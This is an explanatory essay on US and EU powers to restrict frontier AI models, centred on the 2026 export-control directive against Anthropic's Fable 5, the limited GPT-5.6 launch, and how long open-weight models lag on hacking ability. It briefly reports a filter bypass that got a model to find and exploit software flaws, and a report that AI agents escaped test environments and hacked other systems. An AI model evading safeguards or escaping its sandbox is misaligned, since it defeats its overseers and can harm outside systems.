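Some answers may be illegal to give to certain people. If a model explains to a user in another country how to build a controlled weapon part, its developer may have exported technical data without a licence. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that American law already covers such answers. The State and Commerce departments' rules define controlled information by what it lets people do, such as design or produce a listed item, regardless of whether an engineer or a model wrote it.

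The Law Reform Institute tested whether public models can produce technical data controlled under the State Department's arms rules. Its researchers worked with an expert who had helped the department decide which items the rules cover. They asked models from four leading American developers about several categories of military equipment. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled technical data in at least one category.

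The researchers asked straightforward questions and did not try to get around safeguards, so a determined attacker might have obtained more. But they did not build anything to check whether the answers were correct or measure how often models give such answers. They also kept the categories secret to avoid helping others repeat the exercise, which was sensible but makes the result harder for outsiders to check.

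If such an answer is an export, Just Security considers the company that built and runs the model the most defensible choice of exporter, since a user in China who asks the question is the recipient. Commerce's rules define the exporter as the person in the United States with authority to "determine and control" the sending of an item, and the company decides who can use the model and what safeguards it has. Civil penalties do not require proof of fault, so the company might be liable even if the user tricked the model.

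Just Security identifies three problems with companies relying on the exemption for published information, even though models learn largely from public text. A model can combine scattered facts into guidance that nobody has published. The State Department's exemption covers only information released in particular ways, such as through bookshops or libraries, so some web content may not qualify. And a reply to one user is not a publication, even if anyone could have asked the same question.

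Developers are then left with three bad options:

- They could check each answer against the export rules before giving it. But an expert may need hours to classify one piece of technical information, and the result also depends on the user's nationality and location, which people can lie about.
- They could block every subject the rules touch. This would cut off help with much of aerospace, advanced manufacturing and computing, including ordinary study and research.
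- They could answer without export checks and risk penalties.

Verified accounts would make the first option somewhat easier. A provider that had already checked a user's passport and residence status could look both up instantly, as Wybitul's system does with a biosafety certificate. It could then allow some restricted subjects only for users in the United States who are citizens or permanent residents. But the provider would still have to work out which answers contain controlled information, and it would turn away many foreign engineers who could lawfully have received those answers.

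The same problem arises inside AI companies, where a foreign employee might get controlled information from an unreleased model with few safeguards. This could count as a deemed export. The risk is easier to manage here because the company knows who its employees are and can log what they ask. Just Security recommends the technology control plans that universities and defence companies already use.

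### Objections to treating answers as exports

The legal argument is plausible but unsettled. When Just Security published it, the State and Commerce departments had not issued authoritative guidance on model answers, and the institute's expert said only that the information would probably qualify. A company could also argue that it does not "determine" the sending of an answer it never foresaw, though this defense is weaker once tests have shown that its model gives such answers.

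Foreign availability is a problem here too. Just Security acknowledges that American companies could lose business to Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot without any gain in security. The Commerce Department can loosen controls on an item that is also available from foreign suppliers, but it considers items one at a time, and a model can answer questions about thousands of items.

Free speech is a more serious obstacle to controlling answers than to controlling model weights. The reasoning that protected Daniel Bernstein's source code applies more easily to a model's answer, which is usually in plain language that anyone can read. But Bernstein's victory set no lasting precedent, and the government could argue that detailed instructions for a weapon are closer to a working tool than to an opinion.

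Just Security argues that developers could not comply with a rule against ever releasing export-controlled information, because users can get around any filter. It proposes that the government compare what American and foreign models can do, and then set strict standards for the most sensitive technologies and more flexible ones for the rest. Developers could then build reliable classifiers for a few subjects, such as missile guidance, instead of judging every engineering question as an export officer would.

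## When the government decides who gets access

American AI companies mostly decided for themselves who could use their models until June 2026. That month the US Commerce Department demanded an export licence for a whole model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, instead of judging its answers one at a time. Ten days earlier, President Donald Trump had signed an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement. Anthropic responded to the demand by withdrawing the model from everyone, including Americans, for almost three weeks.

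### A voluntary scheme

Officials had worried about AI and hacking since April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Trump's 2 June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", which are models whose hacking abilities pass a threshold that the government sets using classified tests. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. Participating developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and they work with officials to choose those partners.

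The order does not define "trusted partner". Under the order, early access is meant to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, so the term could cover a power company, a bank or a firm that sells security software to either. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told PBS that he welcomed the voluntary approach but worried about the vague criteria for choosing models and partners. He called the NSA director's discretion a "dangerous precedent".

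The public could also wait more than 30 days. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) describes the government's access as lasting up to 30 days before public release. But under the order's wording, the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, and the order does not limit how long they may have it before the public does.

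Trump's order rules out using the framework to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The White House said it was not overseeing all new models, because that would chill free speech and innovation. Just Security pointed out that the president could not have created a mandatory licence anyway without a law authorising it. But that limit applies only to the order's section on frontier models, and another section preserves agencies' existing powers, including the Commerce Department's power to control exports.

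### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. The government had helped test it and had approved the release, according to a person close to the company quoted in a Reuters report published by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter saying it now needed a licence to export Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any country, or to give access to any foreign national, even one living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply.

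The trigger was a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. They had found a way to make Fable identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic and the administration disagree about how serious the finding was and what happened next.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, reports the administration's side as given by David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House AI czar. Sacks said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. He also said that the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that export controls were a last resort.

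Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter did not explain the security concern and that officials had given the company only verbal evidence. It described the bypass as little more than asking Fable to read a particular body of code and repair any flaws. It said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with a weakness like this, no leading company could release anything.

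### Why everyone lost access

Under the directive, an American citizen in Chicago could still have used Fable, but Anthropic shut it off because the directive took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

Anthropic could have blocked much of the traffic from abroad, because a company can usually estimate where a request comes from. But a German engineer on a work visa in Chicago looks the same to Anthropic as the American at the next desk. Permanent residents did not count as foreign nationals, so even a passport would not always have shown whether a user was one. Anthropic would have needed identity and residence documents from users of a model it had released to hundreds of millions of people.

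Business customers made the problem harder. Their software sends requests on behalf of employees and clients whom Anthropic never deals with, so each customer would have had to check its own users and pass on the results. Anthropic also had only one evening, while an employer can manage a deemed export because it has weeks to examine one engineer's papers.

The rule also kept Anthropic's foreign employees from using the models. Rozenshtein warned that this might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

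### Whether export law covers access to a model

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department does not have to publish a rule or invite comments first. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Those letters usually concern particular buyers, whereas Lutnick's covered every foreigner in the world, which was unprecedented.

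The letter was based on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, which it had never done before, according to an expert who spoke to Reuters. The department's regulations let it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

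The main legal doubt is whether using a hosted model counts as exporting it. The model stays on American servers, and Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* describes what crosses the border as access to a capability. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which Commerce treated remote use of cloud software as outside its export rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce power over remote access. That suggests many members thought Commerce lacked that power.

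*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, compares Fable with ordinary software. The deemed-export rule does not cover compiled object code, though a skilled person can sometimes recover the source code from it. Someone who uses Fable receives less than that, because no part of the model reaches their computer.

The government could reply that foreign laboratories can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, as Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing. But the risk of laborious copying does not make sharing object code a controlled release, and it is hard to see why it should make offering a hosted model one.

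Rozenshtein offers the government a better argument, which is that a working exploit might count as controlled technology even if the model that wrote it does not. That could justify controlling some answers. To justify cutting off all access, officials would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block those answers, so the legal question would depend on the disputed facts about the bypass. Lutnick did not make this argument in his letter, which named the two models but no particular kind of answer.

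The directive's scope is another weakness. The military-intelligence rule applies to listed countries, but Lutnick used it to require a licence for users in Canada and Britain too. Mayer Brown does accept that foreign intelligence services might want a model with Mythos's reported abilities.

A control on the weights alone would have been easier to defend in court, because the weights are the technology itself. But it would not have restricted ordinary users' access, since they never receive the weights. The government had also made this approach harder by abandoning the Biden administration's rule on weights.

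Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reports that the company asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the directive. A week later the government lifted the controls, which would let it argue that the court had nothing left to decide. It had made the same argument in Daniel Bernstein's case when it loosened the rules on encryption.

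### The evidence for the directive

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, wrote to Lutnick on 14 June asking him to lift the restrictions. They complained that he had taken the best models from defenders "without any real risk to justify it", according to Cybersecurity Dive. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said almost nobody in the industry believed the action had "any factual basis". He had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones.

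Security companies want strong models for their own work, so the signatories had an interest in the outcome. But others can check the central claim by giving the same task to weaker models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, which Anthropic did not mention in its first statement. Anthropic tested eight other models on that task, including its small Haiku 4.5, and all of them could write such code.

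The administration could still have had a reasonable worry. Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model, so a method that gets past the filters to reach an easy flaw might also reach a difficult one. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. Officials have published no evidence to the contrary, and the critics have the better case on the public evidence.

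Members of Congress also questioned how the department reached its decision. In an 18 June letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), Rep. Liccardo's office pressed Lutnick on the facts and the legally required process. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the directive and were not legally required to. A second agency might have asked for a comparison with weaker models before Anthropic had to shut anything off.

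### How the models came back

On 26 June Lutnick dropped nationality as the test for some users of Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his second letter, which let Anthropic supply the model to organisations on an attached list and to their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign staff could also use it again. A list of organisations is much easier to apply than a rule about nationality, because the provider already knows which organisation holds each account. Fable stayed offline because no list could cover the general public.

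The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report over 99% of the time and sends the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The classifier also interrupts harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic therefore made the product slightly worse for programmers to block something it considered routine defensive work. Testers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department shut down a model whose safeguards its own specialists rated highly.

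The settlement also covers future models. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on how it releases Mythos, Fable and their successors. DW reports that he kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. Anthropic said it would give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign staff to help with testing, and provide computing power for government research.

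The two sides had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass was. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would cover four things: how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score very low on the first measure, since weaker models could do the same. It might score higher on ease of use, because the technique sounds simple. A government could use such scores to decide when to act, provided someone other than the model's developer did the scoring.

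### GPT-5.6 and the August framework

While Fable was offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6. It was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it gave the model to about 20 customers, whom it did not name.

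Accounts differ on how much say the government had over those customers. ABC News reports that the administration approved them. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI said only that it had shared their participation with the government. If officials could reject a customer, they were deciding who got the model.

OpenAI agreed to the request because it thought this was the quickest way to a wide release. But it said such a process should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks, and that it fell below OpenAI's critical threshold for cyber risk.

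The administration gave its approval on 7 July, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, and OpenAI released the model to the public two days later. Sam Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). The public waited only 13 days longer than the first customers, but OpenAI could not have predicted the length of the delay because the government had set no deadline.

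The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) criticised the secrecy, and several senators wrote to ask for details. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. A company that wants to know which models qualify, or a hospital that wants to become a trusted partner, has no public rule to consult.

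The framework leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the framework was never the right tool for the Chinese models Kimi K3 and Qwen, because it depends on developers cooperating with the US government. That explains why the framework omits Chinese companies, but not why an American company should face less scrutiny before publishing weights, which it can never take back, than before offering a hosted model, which it can switch off quickly.

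### Whether this is licensing

The administration says that companies take part voluntarily. This is true of GPT-5.6 in the narrow sense that no law required OpenAI to hold the model back. But the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that OpenAI had good reason to treat a request as an order, because it had just seen Commerce force a competitor's models offline. Like a licensing office, the government then chose or approved the first users and decided when everyone else could have the model.

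The Center accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It worries mainly that a secret process lets the president reward friends. Nothing in the public rules would prevent an administration from, hypothetically, naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic National Committee.

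Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June directive the worst kind of licensing system because officials acted after the release, without a formal test or an agreed threshold. Just Security similarly objected that one-off private orders leave other companies guessing what the government considers dangerous. It said Commerce could fix this by publishing guidance on the threat and how a company can remove it.

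Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government's legal case than most of these critics, and thinks the export powers at least plausibly apply. But he concludes that if the government wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress has to set the standards and the procedure.

Anthropic agrees in principle that the government should be able to block unsafe models. On the day of the directive, it said the process for doing so should be transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power days earlier, along with protection against political favouritism.

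"Licensing" may even be too generous a word for the system. Applicants for an ordinary licence know what evidence to submit, can usually expect reasons for a refusal, and can often appeal. A company that follows the rules can also point to its licence later. Anthropic reportedly had the government's approval for Fable, but that approval protected the company for only three days.

### What a law could provide

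The European Union already has a law that lets officials restrict a model. Its AI Act does not require approval before release. It gives the European Commission powers over general-purpose models, which the Commission has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026:

- Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information from the company. It must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline.
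- Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model if the documents are not enough to judge whether the company is obeying the law, or if it needs to investigate a serious risk across the EU. It can appoint independent experts and ask for access through an API or to the source code.
- Under Article 93, it can ask the company to comply with the law, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may first hold talks with the company, and it can make any promises that come out of them binding.

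A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has a right to be heard and can challenge the Commission in the EU's courts.

Under these powers, the Commission could have asked Anthropic for Amazon's report, tested Fable against weaker models and negotiated a new classifier while the model stayed online. The law does not guarantee this careful approach. The Commission can demand measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", but Article 93 requires only that a withdrawal be necessary and appropriate.

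The European approach is also hard to apply to models before they go on sale. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, because the companies' AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. According to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover such testing because it exempts research.

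US lawmakers have proposed several ways to give the government's power a legal basis. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a model after a catastrophic incident. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three later proposals that would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department with power to evaluate models and block dangerous ones. None of these measures had become law by early December 2026.

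| Law or proposal | When the government would act | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | Mostly after a model goes on sale | Powers to inspect, restrict and recall |
| AI Kill Switch Act | After a catastrophic incident | Orders to slow or shut down a model |
| FRONTIER Act | When the regulator finds a model dangerous | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Before release | An advanced model needs approval |
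| SAFE AI Act (draft) | During development and afterwards | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for harm to outsiders, possible limits on how fast abilities grow |

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to how the FDA treats a new medicine. It would openly require the permission that OpenAI obtained for GPT-5.6 through private talks. Every developer of an advanced model would face the same requirement, so no company could gain an advantage by refusing to cooperate, and the government would have less room to single out a company it disliked.

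Approval before release would not have prevented the dispute over Fable. Officials had reportedly tested the model and agreed to its launch, and they learned of the bypass within days. More testing might have found it sooner, but people keep discovering new bypasses as long as a model is in use. A regulator therefore also needs a way to respond after release that is less drastic than shutting off the model, such as requiring a new classifier by a certain date. Similarly, the FDA can add a warning to a medicine without withdrawing it.

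Approval matters most for open-weight models, because even a recall under the EU's Article 93 could not retrieve published copies. A law that resembled the August framework and left out open models would put the heaviest checks on closed models, where mistakes are easiest to correct.

The burden of an approval system depends heavily on its speed. A company that releases a model every two months would lose half of that time to a 30-day review if the review could not run alongside its own testing. Regulators also face lopsided incentives, since the public may blame them for a disaster they allowed but seldom notices the benefits of a model they delayed. A fixed deadline would help, particularly if the company could release the model when the regulator missed it. But automatic release would be a poor rule for weights, and an understaffed regulator might refuse whatever it had no time to examine.

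The SAFE AI Act could provide better evidence for such decisions, because its evaluators would work inside the companies and see models during development. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. By then the companies would probably have released several more generations of models under the existing arrangements.

### Whether restricting a model restricts speech

A law that requires permission to release a model may conflict with the First Amendment. Americans use models to write, argue and learn, and US courts are especially suspicious of rules that make people get the government's permission before they speak or publish.

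Courts have not settled whether a model's answers are speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* is a lawsuit over the death of a teenager who had used a chatbot. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at that early stage of the case, that the chatbot's answers were speech, but accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. That right may be the stronger argument for Fable's users, because courts would not have to decide whether a machine can be a speaker.

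Legion LegalTech argued in its lawsuit that Fable's answers are "informational materials", a category that includes books and films. The Berman Amendment bars the president from using emergency sanctions powers to block such materials, but Lutnick used a different law, which has no such exemption. Commerce's own rules do, however, exempt software that a company has made widely available, and the Harvard Law Review essay traces both exemptions to the same free-speech values.

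The government's best response is that it wants to control what a model does. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers, the break-in is not speech just because the agent typed its commands as text. This argument is convincing for an agent that attacks a live system, but less so for an explanation of how a flaw works, which could appear in a textbook. The June directive stopped both, along with help with essays and tax returns. A narrower order that required Anthropic to block working exploits would not have affected most of these uses.

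Courts give the government more latitude when national security is at stake. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training foreign terrorist groups, even in peaceful skills such as petitioning the United Nations. That ban covered groups the government had formally designated, whereas Lutnick's directive applied to every foreigner, without any finding about them.

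The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so the government could more easily defend a rule that blocked only users overseas. Foreigners living in the United States have those rights, as do the Americans who lost access to Fable because Anthropic could not tell them apart from other users.

The free-speech objection is strongest against the way the government made its decision. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's system for approving films before they could be shown. It held that the censor must prove its case, that any ban before a court ruling must be brief, and that the court must decide promptly. The judges who ruled for Bernstein applied the same requirements to encryption licences. If a court treated the June directive as a restriction on speech, the directive would probably fail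 these requirements, because Lutnick set no time limit and the government did not have to justify itself to a judge. The MONITOR Act would be more likely to survive a challenge if its final version included clear criteria, a short deadline and quick access to the courts. Even then, a court might apply stricter rules to approval of a general-purpose model than to approval of a medicine, because people use models to express opinions and don't use medicines that way.

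Anthropic could also have made a free-speech claim based on its own statements rather than its model's answers. Earlier in 2026 it had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Defense Department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A federal judge later ruled that the label and two related directives were unlawful retaliation for what the company had said, as the law firm Jones Walker explains. That ruling did not concern export controls. To win a similar case over Fable, Anthropic would have needed to show that officials acted because of its views. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's public celebration of the June directive would have helped its case, but the request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that the government's concern about hacking went beyond one company.

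## How access controls fail, and how much time they buy

Some people will try to get around restrictions on who may use a model, whether a company or a government sets them. They can pose as someone with permission, gain access through an organisation that has permission, exploit a mistake by the provider, or train their own model on the restricted model's answers. They can also wait until another developer publishes a model that is just as good.

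A provider can close a fraudulent account, but it cannot control another company's published weights. Once anyone can download an equivalent model, restricting the original no longer keeps its capabilities from people who want them, so even a restriction that nobody gets past mostly just delays access.

### Getting past the provider

Replacing an identity can be easy. The reseller that Anthropic banned in May 2026 returned within days. The strictest programmes require hardware keys and identity documents, but ordinary subscriptions have much lighter checks.

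Outsiders got into a far more restricted model, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, through a contractor. A small group from a private channel on the chat service Discord was using it on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced it. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location using information that other hackers had stolen from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The group reportedly still had access two weeks later.

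The group had not used the model for cyberattacks, according to the same report. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* adds that Anthropic found no evidence that its core systems were affected. The harm was small because of who got in; a criminal gang with the same access would have had two weeks to use a model that Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report" of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems, so journalists may have known before the company did.

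Leaks become very likely as more people get access. As an invented example, suppose 50 organisations each let 20 people use a model, and each person independently has a 0.1% chance per month of exposing it through carelessness or dishonesty. The chance of at least one leak in the first month is then 63%. With 200 organisations, it is 98%. A provider that gives access to that many people should expect leaks and needs to notice them quickly.

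What leaks also matters. The Discord group could only send requests to a hosted model, so Anthropic could end their access by closing the route they used. Meta could not end access to LLaMA after its weights leaked.

Anthropic had made its own mistake two weeks before the announcement, leaving draft blog posts about Mythos in a publicly readable database. The drafts revealed that the model existed, so the company lost little more than control over when to announce it, but it could not have undone a similar leak of the model's weights.

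Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, copies some of the other model's abilities without a break-in. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If a developer publishes the weights of a model trained this way, the copied abilities spread without the original provider's safeguards.

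Distillation means training one model on another's answers, so keeping Mythos Preview from the public also made it harder to distil. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much distillation has helped Chinese developers, who also have strong research teams, so it is hard to say how much longer an equivalent model would take if providers stopped distillation altogether.

### How far behind open-weight models are

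One way to measure the wait for open-weight models to catch up is to take an open-weight model's score and find how long ago a closed model first reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The lag for the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months.

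The lag in cybersecurity appears to be longer. Lee and Barry (2026) published their estimate, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, in October for the research group Epoch AI. The best open-weight model on their cyber index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two sets of tests. The first has 70 short tasks, from ones a data analyst could manage to ones that take a specialist ten years to learn. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, did about as well on these as closed models released four months earlier. The second tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack on a simulated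 company network. On one such attack, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older.

Estimates of general ability mostly fall between three and five months. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, averaged the gap since January. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measured it by how long a task a model can complete, with length counted in the time a person would need:

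| Estimate | What it measures | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson | General ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | July 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Long simulated attacks | July 2026 | Almost 7 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Lee and Barry | Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | General ability | 3 December 2026 | 3 months |

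### Why the estimates differ

Some of the spread comes from when the lag is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The lag has grown by a day every day since, and will keep growing until a better open-weight model comes out. An average over several months hides these jumps.

The choice of tests matters more. A 32-step attack takes hacking skill but also planning and persistence, where open-weight models seem to be further behind. AISI treats the longer tests as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also cannot always tell whether a model got stuck on a technical problem or lost track of its plan.

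Models may also score higher on tests whose questions are public, because the questions can end up in training data. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds that open models lag by roughly four to six months on the public tests but eight to ten on the private ones. On that evidence, estimates based mainly on public tests understate the lag.

A skilled attacker with good tools may get frontier results from an open-weight model earlier than the estimates imply. One such tool is a harness, the software around a model that lets it run programs, keep notes and try again. In *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, Iozzo found that a good harness closed most of the gap between open-weight models and Claude Opus at finding software flaws. AISI did not tune its tools to the open-weight models it tested and thinks it slightly underestimated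 those models.

Raschka compares open-weight models only with closed models that the public can use, and points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The comparison leaves out Mythos, which is the kind of model that companies restrict. A company deciding whether to hold back its newest model should therefore expect an open-weight model to take more than three months to catch up.

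A large gap in scores can also correspond to a short gap in time. In July AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested an earlier Kimi model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026) includes a test that gives a model a known flaw and asks it to develop a complete exploit. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the model scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. Less than four months later, Moonshot published a successor that AISI found comparable to Mythos 5, although on different tests.

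It is unclear whether open-weight models' lag behind closed models is shrinking. Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can (2 to the power of 4.4/5.5). For open-weight models, Mozilla estimates that the length doubles every 3.9 months, which would close the gap in about 11 months if both trends continued. But the average overall lag listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* grew from about three months in October 2025 to about four in May 2026.

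### From Mythos Preview to an open-weight equivalent

Lee and Barry's six to seven months, counted from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, would have ended between 7 October and 7 November. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 211 days after the announcement.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls Kimi K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to reach Mythos 5's level. It arrived just under five months after Mythos 5, which came out in June as the successor to Mythos Preview. AISI concludes that the gap between closed and open-weight models has broadly held, while the hacking ability of models that anyone can download has increased.

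*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that AISI compared Kimi and Mythos 5 on new simulated company networks with stronger defences than its earlier ones. On a small network, Kimi completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Each successful attack by Kimi cost about $42.

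Ten attempts are far too few to tell which model is better. A true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% could plausibly produce three successes. The networks had no staff trying to stop the attack, and neither model completed AISI's hardest network, so the result does not show that Kimi could break into a well-defended company.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights. AISI still found that the model matched Mythos 5, and Kimi refused none of AISI's tasks. An earlier model, GLM-5.2, also refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in a set of outside tests, The Next Web reported in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

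The restriction on Mythos Preview may have become less useful even before November. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) argues that GLM-5.3, whose weights were out by mid-September, had already crossed the threshold. Lee and Barry's estimate gives some reason to doubt this, because if they counted from GLM-5.3's release, it had only matched closed models from March or earlier, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Depending on who is right, the restriction bought five to seven months.

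By then, two newer closed models from OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had completed the hardest network, which neither Kimi nor Mythos 5 had completed. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach that level in 2027. By restricting each new model in turn, a company can keep the newest abilities scarce for several months at a time, though no particular ability stays scarce for long.

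### What defenders did with the time

Two weeks after the launch, Mozilla announced that it had found and fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser using Mythos Preview. In May, Anthropic said that its first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

Far fewer flaws have been fixed than found. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, reported that by September the finders had disclosed only about 10% of the flaws and developers had fixed fewer than 1%. According to a VulnCheck count reported by Infosecurity Magazine in November, Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI listed 217 as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers.

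These figures seem to conflict because they count different things:

| Figure | What it counts | Out of what |
|---|---|---|
| 271 | Flaws that Mozilla repaired | One company's own browser |
| More than 10,000 | Serious flaws that partners found by May | No total given, and no count of repairs |
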